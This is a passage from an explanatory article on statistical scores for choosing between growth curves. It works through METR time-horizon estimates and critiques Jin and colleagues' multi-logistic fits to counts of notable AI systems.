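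AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would match new readings from the same process at the same dates. For a record of AI progress from 1950 to 2023, those readings would be a second measurement of the same years, so AIC does not estimate how well the curve would forecast 2030.

*Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, points out that AIC also requires parameters that maximise the likelihood. The formula still gives a number for a curve drawn by eye or a fit stuck in a local minimum, but Akaike's correction does not apply to it. The formula also assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for a running total.

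### AICc and BIC

Akaike's result holds for large samples. With few data points, each parameter flatters the fit by more than 2, and AICc adds a correction:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (N − k − 1)

Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc over AIC unless the data contain more than about 40 points per parameter, counting parameters in the curve that has the most. For a three-wave curve with ten parameters, that means more than about 400 points, and Jin and colleagues had 60. With 60 points, AICc adds 4.5 to the AIC of the ten-parameter curve and 0.4 to the AIC of the three-parameter logistic curve.

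Analysts also count k differently. Burnham and Anderson, like Hyndman, include the error variance σ² because the fit has to estimate it. LMFIT leaves it out. Its example with 101 points has three parameters and an RSS of 3.409, and 101 ln(3.409/101) + 2 × 3 reproduces the printed AIC of −336.26. Counting σ² adds 2 to every curve's AIC, so the ranking stays the same, but it can change the ranking by AICc because the correction increases more for curves that already have many parameters.

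With 60 data points, counting the error variance as a parameter changes the AICc gap between three- and ten-parameter models by only 0.7. In very small samples, it can make AICc undefined. For a straight line fitted to four METR estimates, the correction is 12 if k = 2 (slope and intercept), but if k = 3 (with the error variance included), the divisor n − k − 1 is zero.

BIC, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, replaces the 2 with the logarithm of the number of points:

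BIC = N ln(RSS/N) + k ln N

With 60 points, each parameter adds 4.1 to BIC, about twice what it adds to AIC. BIC approximates how probable each curve is given the data, assuming all were equally probable beforehand. With enough data, BIC is lowest for the simplest of the candidates that come closest to the truth.

Burnham and Anderson prefer AIC for most real data because, they argue, real processes have a few large effects and many smaller ones, so more data justify more parameters. They argue that BIC does better when there are only a few large effects. They also show that AIC can be read as a Bayesian method with unequal starting probabilities for the models, which they call "savvy" because the probabilities depend on the amount of data. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) objects that these starting probabilities strongly favour complex curves.

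By Burnham and Anderson's formula, using AIC with 60 points amounts to assuming prior odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favor of a ten-parameter curve over a three-parameter one. An analyst who would not accept those odds has a reason to use BIC. A ranking that holds under both AIC and BIC does not depend on the choice.

### Reading the differences

A single AIC value can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on the number of data points and their units. Only Δ, the difference between a curve's AIC and the lowest AIC in the comparison, is meaningful. A difference of 10 means the same whether the scores are 20 and 30 or 280,000 and 280,010. The table shows Burnham and Anderson's rules of thumb for interpreting Δ. It also gives the evidence ratio exp(Δ/2), which is the likelihood of the best curve relative to the other after the penalty for parameters.

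| Δ | Support for the curve with the higher AIC | Evidence ratio in favour of the best curve |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Substantial | Up to 2.7 |
| 4 to 7 | Considerably less | 7 to 33 |
| Over 10 | Essentially none | Over 148 |

Akaike weights turn the differences into shares that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

For chip density, Burg and Ausubel's two-wave and exponential curves have AICc values 6 and 20 higher than the six-wave curve's. The weights are 95 per cent for six waves, 5 per cent for two and 0.004 per cent for the exponential curve. Without the six-wave curve in the comparison, the two-wave curve would have had 99.9 per cent. A weight therefore measures a curve's support relative to the other curves compared, so a curve can have a high weight and still fit the data poorly.

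Burnham and Anderson also use the weights to average the models' predictions instead of relying only on the best-scoring model. This works badly if one candidate is a hyperbolic curve, because even a 1 per cent weight on it makes the average infinite at the critical date.

AIC values can be compared only if every curve is fitted to the same data points on the same scale. The previous section has two exponential fits to four METR estimates. The fit with logarithmic errors has an AIC of about −5 when the residuals are in natural logarithms, and the fit with absolute errors has an AIC of 18 when they are in minutes. The logarithmic fit seems better by 23, but that difference is not meaningful because the residuals are on different scales.

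But these two AICs are not directly comparable, because one likelihood is a density per unit of log time and the other a density per minute. Adding 2 Σ ln yᵢ, which is 33.7 here, to the first AIC converts it to minutes. The logarithmic fit then has an AIC of 29, which is 11 worse than the other fit's, so it appeared better only because the first comparison mixed two scales. Four points are still far too few to settle which kind of error is right.

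### MAPE

MAPE gives the average size of a miss as a share of the true value:

MAPE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(tᵢ)| / yᵢ

Multiplying by 100 gives a percentage. The units cancel, so an analyst can compare errors in time horizons with errors in counts of papers.

An error of one system when the true count is one adds as much to MAPE as an error of 700 systems when the true count is 700. The logistic curve can therefore have a MAPE of 50 per cent while typically missing by only 21.5 systems, because the early counts were small and missing them by a few systems is a large percentage error. The curve's MAPE depends largely on years that had almost no effect on the fit, which used absolute errors.

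MAPE also treats high and low predictions unequally. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, note that a prediction below the true value can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, while the error of a prediction above it has no limit. Hyndman's post *Errors on percentage errors*, on his blog Hyndsight, repeats an example. Predicting 100 when the truth is 150 is an error of 33 per cent, but predicting 150 when the truth is 100 is an error of 50 per cent. The direction is easy to get wrong, and Hyndman admits in the post that he and Anne Koehler stated it backwards in a 2006 paper.

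MAPE penalises an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor, though it treats equal absolute errors alike. Against a true value of 100, predictions of 90 and 110 are both wrong by 10 per cent. Hyndman doubts that arguments about symmetry are useful in general, but they are useful for exponential growth, because being wrong by a factor of two matters equally in either direction. The fit with absolute errors to METR's estimates puts GPT-4's time horizon too low by a factor of 16, which MAPE counts as an error of 94 per cent. A horizon too high by the same factor would count as an error of 1,500 per cent. Averaged over the four AI systems, that fit has a MAPE of 30 per cent, slightly better than the 32 per cent of the fit with logarithmic errors.

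As a result, choosing the curve with the lowest MAPE tends to favour low predictions. Suppose repeated measurements of the same quantity give 50, 100 and 200. Predicting the middle value, 100, gives a MAPE of 50 per cent, while predicting the lowest, 50, gives a MAPE of 42 per cent. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* recommends using the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to truth instead, especially for data whose scatter grows with their level. In this example, the average absolute value of that logarithm is lower for a prediction of 100 than for 50.

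MAPE is unusable when a true value is zero, because the percentage error can then be infinite or undefined, and true values close to zero can produce very large errors (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*). A count of AI systems that begins at zero has this problem. The "symmetric" MAPE, which divides by the average of the prediction and the true value, is a poor remedy because it equals 2 when the true value is zero, whatever the forecast (Kolassa, 2026, *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*).

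Hyndman and Koehler prefer to divide each error by the average error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last value. This works when the series contains zeros, but the naive forecast always lags behind a fast-growing series, so almost any growth curve will look good by comparison.

Percentage errors also require a meaningful zero, which the ECI lacks. An error of 3 points at a score of 150 is 2 per cent, but subtracting 100 from every score would make the same error 6 per cent.

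### R squared

R squared compares the curve with a flat line at the average of the data, ȳ:

R² = 1 − RSS / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R squared has no units. It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a curve that fits no better than a flat line at the mean of the data, and negative for a curve that fits worse.

A flat line at the average fits rising data poorly, so even a curve of the wrong shape can have a high R squared. In the record that Jin and colleagues used, the yearly totals typically lie about 170 systems from their average. The logistic curve typically misses by about 21, which gives an R squared of 1 − (21/170)², or about 0.985. A straight line fitted to the squares of the numbers from 0 to 10 has an R squared of 0.93, although the squares curve steadily upwards.

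R squared also depends on the scale. When it is calculated in minutes, the fit to METR's estimates that uses absolute errors has an R squared of 0.9996, and the fit that uses logarithmic errors has 0.83. When it is calculated on the logarithms, the values are 0.48 for absolute errors and 0.97 for logarithmic errors.

R squared also doesn't penalize extra parameters. Adjusted R squared is meant to correct this by replacing the RSS with RSS/(N − k) and dividing the sum in the denominator by N − 1. But the denominator is the same for every curve, so adjusted R squared ranks the curves exactly as reduced chi-squared does when computed without measurement errors. Reporting both therefore doesn't provide a second check on the ranking.

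Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, tested the scores on data whose true curve they knew. The true curve was a three-parameter S-shaped curve fitted to laboratory measurements of DNA copying. They calculated its height at 26 evenly spaced points, added random noise at six levels, from 0.1 to 4 per cent of the data's range, and made 2,000 data sets at each level. They then fitted nine S-shaped curves with three to five parameters, including the true one, to every data set.

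Adjusted R squared barely distinguished the nine curves. At the second-lowest noise level, it averaged 0.99998 for the true curve and 0.99958 for another curve with the same number of parameters. But their AICc values differed by 78, which corresponds to an evidence ratio of more than 10¹⁶. At the highest noise level, all nine curves still had an average adjusted R squared above 0.99. The next table gives the percentage of data sets in which the true curve ranked first on each score.

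| Score | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICc | 82.4 | 83.4 | 49.1 |
| BIC | 83.0 | 84.2 | 49.5 |
| Adjusted R squared | 43.4 | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| Residual variance, RSS/(N − k) | 42.9 | 47.0 | 33.4 |
| Reduced chi-squared closest to 1 | 28.4 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

Choosing by adjusted R squared or residual variance often led to curves with four or five parameters. With 26 points, adding a fourth parameter only changes the divisor from 23 to 22, which is too small a penalty. The full reduced chi-squared did worst, even though Spiess and Neumeyer calculated it with the exact size of the noise. At the middle noise level, five of the nine curves had average scores between 0.997 and 1.004, while the score for a single data set has a standard deviation of about √(2/26), or 0.28. Which of the five came closest to 1 in a given data set was therefore mostly luck.

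The simulation is a strong case against ranking nonlinear curves by R squared, but it probably overstates how reliable AICc and BIC are in practice. The true curve was among the candidates and had the fewest parameters, the noise was independent, and the data covered almost the whole S-curve. These conditions may not hold for records of AI progress. Burnham and Anderson also object to judging scores by how often they pick out the true curve, because with real data no candidate is exactly true.

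### What each score can compare

| Score | Rewards | Ignores | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced chi-squared with measurement errors | Residuals about as large as the measurement errors | Flexibility that the parameter count misses | Curves whose scores differ by less than the noise, about √(2/N) |
| Reduced chi-squared without them | Small residuals in the units of the data, with a mild charge for parameters | How accurate the data are | Fits to data in different units |
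| AIC and AICc | A close match to a repeat of the same measurements | Whether even the best candidate fits well | Fits to different data points or on different scales |
| BIC | The simplest curve that fits about as well as any other | Whether even the best candidate fits well | Fits to different data points or on different scales |
| MAPE | Small percentage errors, and predictions that run low | The number of parameters | Data that include zero or have an arbitrary zero |
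| R squared | Beating a flat line, mostly at the points far from the average | The number of parameters | Fits to different series, or on different scales |

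## Why a curve with more parameters can rank worse

Adding a bend or a wave to a growth curve usually brings it closer to the data, but the more flexible curve can still rank below a simpler one. This low rank can be correct, since the improvement may be too small to offset the penalty for the extra parameters, the formula may have the wrong shape, or the curve may fit noise and so predict new data badly. It can also be a mistake. The program may have missed the curve's best fit, or the analyst may have fitted the curve to one measure of error and scored it on another.

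### The break-even rule

With the least-squares formula for AIC, an extra parameter adds 2 to the score and changes the first term by N ln(RSS₂/RSS₁), where RSS₁ belongs to the simpler curve and RSS₂ to the richer one. The AIC falls only if that change is below −2. The RSS therefore has to drop by a share of more than

1 − exp(−2/N)

For BIC, ln N replaces the 2. For AICc, the required drop also depends on how many parameters the curve already has. The table gives the drop needed to justify a third parameter. Its last column shows how often a third parameter, here a quadratic term, would lower the AIC by chance if the true curve were a straight line with independent, normally distributed errors.

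| Data points | AIC | BIC | AICc | Useless parameter lowers AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.3% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 17% of the time |
| 15 | 12.5% | 16.5% | 19% | 22% of the time |
| 6 | 28% | 26% | 81% | 36% of the time |

With fewer than eight points, BIC penalizes extra parameters less than AIC does, despite its reputation for strictness, because its penalty per parameter, ln N, is then below AIC's penalty of 2. In very small samples, AICc penalizes them far more than either. The stricter penalty is needed because, with six points, AIC would pick the quadratic over a true straight line more than a third of the time (last column).

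If a curve has several extra parameters, the 2 in the rule is multiplied by the number of extra parameters. Adding a wave to a multi-logistic curve adds three parameters, so with 60 points the new wave has to cut the RSS by 9.5 per cent to lower the AIC and by 18.5 per cent to lower the BIC.

The AIC and BIC both add the full penalty for a parameter whether or not the data constrain it, as *The Nanohertz Gravitational Wave Astronomer* (2021) points out. A full Bayesian comparison averages the fit over all the values a parameter might take, so it does not penalize a parameter that has no effect on the fit. This difference matters for forecasts because a wave of AI progress that starts after the last data point cannot reduce the RSS, so including it always adds 6 to the AIC and, with 60 points, 12.3 to the BIC. The lower rank means that the data give no reason to include the wave, but it is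 not evidence that no wave is coming.

The penalty also complicates the rule of thumb that a curve within 2 AIC units of the best one has substantial support. Adding a useless parameter to the best curve raises its AIC by at most 2 units, so the new curve still falls within that range. Arnold, in *Uninformative parameters and model selection using Akaike's information criterion*, says it is a common mistake to treat such a curve as a serious competitor. Before counting a curve as a close second, an analyst should check whether it is only the best curve with an added parameter.

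### Curves that do not contain one another

Adding parameters within a nested family can never raise the lowest possible RSS, but a curve from a different family can have more parameters and still fit worse. For example, an exponential curve with two parameters perfectly fits the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in years 0 to 5. The best quadratic has three parameters and leaves an RSS of 9.7, so it ranks worse even without a penalty for the extra parameter. It starts at 2.0, dips to 0.7 in year 1, and predicts 47 for year 6, when steady doubling would give 64.

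This is how the polynomial that Jin and colleagues fitted to the total number of AI systems could have more parameters than their exponential curve and still rank below it.

Whether one curve is nested in another can depend on the scale. A quadratic fitted to the logarithms of the data includes exponential growth as a special case, but a quadratic fitted to the raw values does not. When a polynomial ranks below an exponential on raw values, the result may show only that the polynomial has the wrong shape. On logarithms, the polynomial can rank lower only on a penalised score, on new data, or because of an error in the fitting.

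LibreTexts' *AICs for model selection* notes that the usual hypothesis test for an added term requires nested formulas, meaning that one contains the other, whereas adjusted R squared can compare formulas whether or not they are nested. AIC doesn't require nesting either, which is one reason it suits comparisons between such different curves.

### A search that stops too early

If a curve includes a simpler one as a special case but has a higher RSS on the same data and the same scale, the fitting algorithm has failed to find the curve's best fit. This failure can raise the AIC by more than the penalty for the extra parameters. With 60 points, stopping at an RSS 10 per cent above the true minimum adds 5.7 to the AIC, almost as much as three unnecessary parameters.

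A good fix is to start the search for the richer curve's parameters from the simpler curve's best fit. For a multi-logistic curve, this means keeping the waves already found and adding one with a very small ceiling. The Levenberg–Marquardt method accepts only steps that lower the RSS, so the result cannot be noticeably worse than the simpler fit. The new ceiling should not be exactly zero, because the midpoint and growth rate of a wave with no height don't affect the curve, so the program has no basis for adjusting them. The small wave is worth trying at several dates.

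Limits on the parameters can also make a curve with more parameters rank worse. If the analyst requires every wave to have a ceiling of at least 50, the three-wave curve can't reduce to a two-wave curve, so the two are not nested.

A three-wave fit may pass this check by beating the two-wave fit and still be well short of the best possible three-wave fit. The check doesn't work for curves that do not nest, such as LPPL and a multi-logistic curve, so the analyst has to rely on running the search from many starting points.

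### Fitting to one measure and scoring on another

More parameters guarantee a closer fit only on the measure that the program minimised. Suppose the readings are 4, 1 and 7 in years 0, 1 and 2. The best constant by least squares is 4, with an RSS of 18. The best straight line runs from 2.5 to 5.5 and has an RSS of 13.5. But the line has a MAPE of 120 per cent, against 114 per cent for the constant. The line ranks worse on MAPE even though the constant is a special case of it and the program found the best least-squares fit for both. Compared with the constant, the line's error is 1.5 smaller on the reading of 7 and 1.5 larger on the reading of 4, and 1.5 is a larger percentage of 4 than of 7.

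The same mismatch affects records of AI progress. For the total number of AI systems, Jin and colleagues' logistic curve has a better AIC than their exponential curve (371 against 444) but a worse MAPE (0.50 against 0.35). This happens because the early decades dominate the MAPE but barely affect the fit.

When curves are fitted to one measure and scored on another, the result can also look like a failed search for the best parameters. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) report a mean squared error of 2,875 for a curve with two exponential parts and 340 for a single exponential curve. The two-part formula contains the single exponential as a limiting case. However, they fitted the two-part curve to successes on individual tasks and the single exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, then scored both in minutes. They acknowledge that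 this comparison is not fair.

The analyst can check for a failed search by scoring both curves on the measure that the program minimised. If the curve with more parameters scores better on that measure, the search may be fine, and the rankings differ because the two measures weight errors differently.

### Following the noise

A curve can score better on every in-sample comparison and still predict new data worse. Extending the calculation behind AIC's penalty from one parameter to k gives the size of the effect. For curves that are linear in their parameters and have the right shape, the expected sum of squared errors is (N − k)σ² on the data used for the fit and (N + k)σ² on a second set of measurements at the same dates, where σ² is the noise variance. Each unnecessary parameter therefore lowers the expected error on the fitted data by σ² and raises it on the new data by the same amount.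 With six points, replacing a line with an unnecessary quadratic changes the expected error from 4σ² to 3σ² on the fitted data and from 8σ² to 9σ² on the new data.

METR's standard method relates success to task length with S-shaped curves, giving each AI system its own horizon and slope. In a check of its modelling choices, METR also tried a single slope for all systems. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted the curves, and predicted the results on the missing tasks. The variant with a shared slope predicted these results better than any other variant tested, by both squared error and likelihood, because estimating a separate slope for each system added more noise than information.

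A few failures on easy tasks can add that noise by flattening the curve of success rate against task length, so that it crosses 50 per cent at longer tasks. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the system succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result about slopes when they re-estimated METR's horizons. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 held-out scores. They then replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and log human time with a flexible curve, also shared by all the AI systems, and all 12 scores improved even though the change added parameters. METR had earlier given each system its own flexible curve, which did not improve predictions. The difference seems to be how much data is available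 to estimate each parameter. Results from all 26 systems determine the shared curve, while a separate slope or curve depends on one system's results.

### Six AI systems, worked through

The six values below come from the table METR published in January 2026 with its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. They are a subset of its series, chosen to keep the arithmetic short, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't settle how fast AI is progressing. The last two columns are least-squares fits of the base-2 logarithm of the horizon against the exact release date, converted back to minutes.

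| AI system | Release | METR's estimate | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 83 | 72 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 105 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 123 | 116 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 175 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 287 | 349 |

The line has a constant doubling time of 5.0 months. In the quadratic, the doubling time shortens from 7.2 months when GPT-4 was released to 3.7 months when Claude Opus 4.5 was released. The scores follow, with reduced chi-squared computed without measurement errors.

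| Score | Line (k = 2) | Quadratic (k = 3) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.466 | 0.306 | Quadratic |
| R squared | 0.983 | 0.989 | Quadratic |
| Reduced chi-squared | 0.117 | 0.102 | Quadratic |
| AIC | −11.3 | −11.8 | Quadratic |
| BIC | −11.7 | −12.5 | Quadratic |
| AICc | −7.3 | 0.2 | Line |

The third parameter reduces the RSS by 34 per cent, which is more than the 28 per cent needed to favour the quadratic under AIC but less than the 81 per cent needed under AICc. The AIC difference of 0.5 gives an evidence ratio of only 1.3 in favour of the quadratic, while the AICc difference of 7.5 gives a ratio of about 42 in favour of the line. *Information Criteria for Deciding between Normal Regression Models* (2013) counts the error variance as a parameter, which changes the AICc values to 2.7 for the line and 30.2 for the quadratic. Because there are only six points, this choice widens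 the gap from 7.5 to 27.5, but AICc favours the line either way.

The quadratic's lead on AIC depends on a small difference in one measurement. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 305 minutes instead of 320, the line would have the lower AIC, and METR's 95 per cent interval for that system runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Using the intervals for all six systems to set the measurement errors gives the line a full reduced chi-squared of about 0.6. The line therefore already fits the points as closely as their stated accuracy allows, leaving no misfit for the quadratic's extra term to explain.

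The bend also depends on a single system, GPT-4. Without it, a quadratic fitted to the other five systems, all from 2025, shows growth slowing down. Extended back to March 2023, that quadratic gives GPT-4 a horizon of 0.04 seconds, while a line fitted to the same five systems gives 1.1 minutes. If Claude Opus 4.5 is left out instead, the line predicts a horizon of 274 minutes for it and the quadratic predicts 504, compared with METR's figure of 320. The line is the safer predictor on these two tests.

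The choice of subset also affects the comparison. METR's table includes a later version of GPT-4, from November 2023, at 3.6 minutes. Adding it as a seventh point increases the quadratic's lead on AIC to 2.0 and reduces the line's lead on AICc to 3.0.

The two forecasts differ by ten months. The line reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in January 2028, and the quadratic reaches it in March 2027. Even if each curve has the right shape, the standard error of its height at that point is 0.5 doublings for the line and 1.6 doublings for the quadratic. An error of 1.6 doublings changes the horizon by a factor of three.

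Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The line predicts a horizon of 6.7 hours for it, and the quadratic predicts 9.2 hours. METR estimated 11 hours 59 minutes. Both predictions were too low, but the quadratic's was closer, even though AICc ranked the quadratic far behind the line.

That doesn't mean AICc failed, because its penalty guards against bends that a small sample cannot support, and the January sample could not support this one. The penalty cannot reveal the true curve, and Burnham and Anderson (2002) reject the idea that a simple true model even exists in biology. They describe selection as a search for the best approximation that the data can support. That approximation can change with more data. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 as a seventh point raises the quadratic's lead on AIC to 5.1 and leaves the two curves practically tied on AICc.

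However, the new point is not quite comparable with the other six, because it came after a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026 and they came before. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier ones by less. Applying it to the six values would probably lower the later ones most and so weaken the upward bend.

Which curve fits better also depends on which tasks are included. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is closer to the line's prediction than to the quadratic's. Most other systems' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the public tasks, and attributes the drop to a few optimisation problems that the system is strong at.

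## The five curves compared on AI history from 1950 to 2023

Jin and colleagues fitted a multi-logistic curve, LPPL, a single logistic curve, an exponential curve and a polynomial to the same record of AI history, and ranked them by reduced chi-squared, AIC, MAPE and R squared. Some of the scores in the paper contradict one another, but they do not appear to have published a corrected table or a journal version since posting it in February 2025.

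### The record of notable systems

The data come from Our World in Data, which republishes counts compiled by Epoch AI. Its *Cumulative share of notable artificial intelligence systems by researcher affiliation* explains that each year's figure is that year's new systems added to all the earlier ones. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), Epoch AI calls a system notable if it meets at least one of five criteria: a training cost above a million dollars, more than a million users a month, a large number of citations, historical importance, or results better than any earlier system's. Because of the cost criterion, higher spending alone can raise the count.

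Jin and colleagues used four series: all systems, systems from academia, systems from industry, and collaborations between the two. Our World in Data's *Share of notable AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2024) defines a collaboration as a system with at least 30 per cent of its authors from each side. It also lists non-profits and research collectives, which have no separate series in the comparison. Each series has 60 data points between 1950 and 2023, so 14 of the 74 years are missing.

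### Five curves and four scores

These are the printed scores for all systems together.

| Curve | Reduced chi-squared | AIC | MAPE | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-logistic, three waves | 14.46 | 168.55 | 0.0343 | 0.9996 |
| LPPL | 15.45 | 168.88 | 0.1540 | 0.9995 |
| Logistic | 462.21 | 371.08 | 0.4975 | 0.9847 |
| Exponential | 1,600.71 | 443.68 | 0.3469 | 0.9452 |
| Polynomial | 2,322.37 | 467.94 | 1.2194 | 0.9231 |

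The next table gives AIC and MAPE for the other three series. The multi-logistic curve has three waves for academia and two each for industry and collaborations.

| Curve | Academia: AIC | MAPE | Industry: AIC | MAPE | Collaboration: AIC | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-logistic | 86.80 | 0.0423 | 115.63 | 0.0924 | 8.72 | 0.0762 |
| LPPL | 156.55 | 0.0835 | 120.41 | 0.1205 | 14.90 | 0.3305 |
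| Logistic | 235.16 | 0.2389 | 242.46 | 0.5688 | 62.01 | 0.1694 |
| Exponential | 242.02 | 0.2676 | 426.72 | 0.9124 | 372.67 | 4.0780 |
| Polynomial | 249.20 | 0.3318 | 405.78 | 2.1946 | 324.20 | 4.4485 |

The multi-logistic curve ranks first on every score in every series, apart from two ties with LPPL on R squared. Jin and colleagues conclude that it describes the history of AI almost perfectly. They also say that the exponential curve's low rank "strongly refutes" the view they attribute to Ray Kurzweil, that AI will keep growing exponentially.

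### The fitted waves and the forecast

The forecast comes from the waves of the winning curve. Each wave's width W is the reciprocal of its growth rate. Jin and colleagues take each wave's span as 2σ either side of its midpoint, where σ = πW/√3, so it runs from about 3 to 97 per cent of the wave's ceiling. They cut the span off at 1950.

| Series | Wave | Ceiling | Midpoint | Width in years | Span |
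|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | First | 15 | 1957.3 | 2.25 | 1950–1965 |
| | Second | 63 | 1993.3 | 7.32 | 1967–2020 |
| | Third | 1,665 | 2024.5 | 4.33 | 2009–2040 |
| Academia | First | 15 | 1958.4 | 2.78 | 1950–1969 |
| | Second | 21 | 1986.2 | 3.09 | 1975–1997 |
| | Third | 310 | 2017.6 | 5.45 | 1998–2037 |
| Industry | Second | 24 | 1996.3 | 13.66 | 1950–2046 |
| | Third | 597 | 2022.8 | 2.87 | 2012–2033 |
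| Collaboration | Second | 4 | 1996.9 | 1.77 | 1990–2003 |
| | Third | 285 | 2021.7 | 3.12 | 2010–2033 |

The third wave of the combined series grows fastest around 2024, and Jin and colleagues expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040. Fading here means fewer new systems each year, since the running total cannot fall. With the printed values, the third wave adds about 96 systems a year at its midpoint, 28 in 2035 and 10 in 2040. The total rises from 770 in 2023 to 1,700 in 2040.

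Jin and colleagues support the forecast by arguing that large language models extend deep learning rather than start a new wave. These models still invent facts, need a great deal of computing power and learn poorly from sparse data. The forecast therefore holds only if no fundamental innovation arrives. But Jin and colleagues also expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out, as happened with the first two. Their conclusion that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future assumes that no such breakthrough occurs, and the curve provides no evidence about that because it has no fourth wave.

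They also interpret the waves historically, saying that the second lasted longest and laid the foundations for deep learning with work such as long short-term memory networks. The second wave is the longest in the combined series, but it is much shorter than the third in academia, where much of that work began. In industry, it spans 1950 to 2046, outlasting the third by 13 years, and looks like a slow background trend rather than a historical wave.

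The fitted curves also give inconsistent forecasts. In 2023, the curves for academia, industry and collaborations add up to 768 systems, almost the same as the 771 on the combined curve, which is fitted to all systems. Their ceilings, however, add up to 1,255, compared with 1,743 for the combined curve. All three had passed the midpoint of their third wave by 2023, and their sum grows fastest in 2022, two years before the combined curve does. The same method applied to the same systems thus gives one plateau that is 39 per cent higher than the other. This is probably because the third wave of the combined curve had reached only 42 per cent of its ceiling in 2023, which is too early to estimate the ceiling well.

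### Refits to other series

Jin and colleagues next fitted new curves to other series, using all the data each time. They call this cross-validation, a term that usually means fitting a curve to part of the data and predicting the rest.

The main series is the number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. A single logistic curve was fitted to it, on the grounds that these years fall mainly within the third wave. The curve has a midpoint of 2024.9, a ceiling of about 389,000 papers, and a span that ends in 2036. Across eight subfields, the midpoint ranges from 2018.9 for data structures and algorithms to 2027.0 for human-computer interaction.

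The two midpoints for AI as a whole, 2024.5 and 2024.9, are close, but both records end in 2023, and logistic fits made early in a curve's growth tend to put the midpoint near the end of the data. That bias alone could produce this result, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Jin and colleagues also do not give scores for rival curves on the full set of AI papers. They compare two curves on papers that mention large language models, where the logistic curve has a higher R squared than the exponential, though it also has at least one more parameter.

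The other two series are the number of internet users and the average number of transistors on new graphics chips. Logistic curves fitted to them level off after 2035, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that training data and computing power will run short. More internet users produce more text and images, but users would keep producing data even if their number leveled off.

### Recovering the parameter counts

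The paper does not list how many parameters each curve had, but the calculation that gave k = 3 for the logistic curve on all systems can be repeated for the other rows. The RSS implied by the reduced chi-squared goes into the formula for AIC:

AIC = N ln(χ²ᵣ(N − k)/N) + 2k

Here χ²ᵣ is the printed reduced chi-squared, N is 60, and k is the whole number that reproduces the printed AIC. For the exponential curve on all systems, the printed AIC is 443.68. Setting k = 1 gives 443.68 and k = 2 gives 444.66, so k was 1. The values of k and the other recalculated figures below are not in the paper.

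The method works for 16 of the 20 rows. The multi-logistic curve had nine parameters with three waves and six with two, so it had three per wave and no offset, although the formula in the paper includes an offset. The logistic curve and the polynomial each had three parameters in every series, so the polynomial is a quadratic.

The exponential curve had one parameter in all four series instead of the usual two. *Fit Results and Outputs*, a manual page for software built on LMFIT, describes the parameter count as including only those the program can vary. Jin and colleagues used LMFIT itself, so they probably fixed the starting level.

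### An exponential curve with a fixed start

The fixed level can be tentatively inferred from the printed numbers. The multi-logistic curve is typically within 4 systems of the combined count, so its yearly values can approximate the data. The reconstruction below assumes the 60 points are the years 1964 to 2023 and adds the curve's RSS to account for the data's scatter around it.

The exponential curve was apparently forced through exactly 1 system in 1950, so only its growth rate could be adjusted. The best curve with that constraint has an RSS of about 95,300, compared with 94,442 calculated from the printed scores. For industry, the corresponding figures are about 70,900 and 71,187. Both pairs agree to within 1 per cent.

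That restriction accounts for nearly all of its distance from the logistic curve:

| Series | Exponential AIC, as printed | Exponential AIC, free level (reconstructed) | Logistic AIC, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 443.68 | about 375 | 371.08 |
| Industry | 426.72 | about 245 | 242.46 |

The reconstruction is too rough to settle the remaining differences of 3 or 4 points, but it removes the evidence that a single logistic curve describes these two series much better than a single exponential. In academia, even the restricted exponential is only 7 points behind, because a start at 1 in 1950 happens to suit the data.

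A free exponential would still rank far below the multi-logistic curve, so Jin and colleagues are right that one constant growth rate does not describe the whole period. This is mostly because growth sped up. On their fitted curve, the total grew by about 5 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in 2010 and 16 per cent in 2018, before growth slowed to 13 per cent in 2023. A ceiling would slow growth, so only the last few years are evidence for one. Kurzweil's view was that growth would continue, and a poor fit caused by acceleration does not refute it.

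The quadratic's low rank is equally weak evidence about growth. The quadratic has two more parameters than the exponential curve, yet its RSS for academia is higher (3,455 against 3,277). Its RSS is also higher for all systems combined, but lower for industry and collaborations, where the exponential's fixed start worsens its fit most.

### The log-periodic rows

LPPL is the only curve whose printed scores are inconsistent with each other. The table shows the AIC implied by its reduced chi-squared, assuming LPPL has the usual seven parameters.

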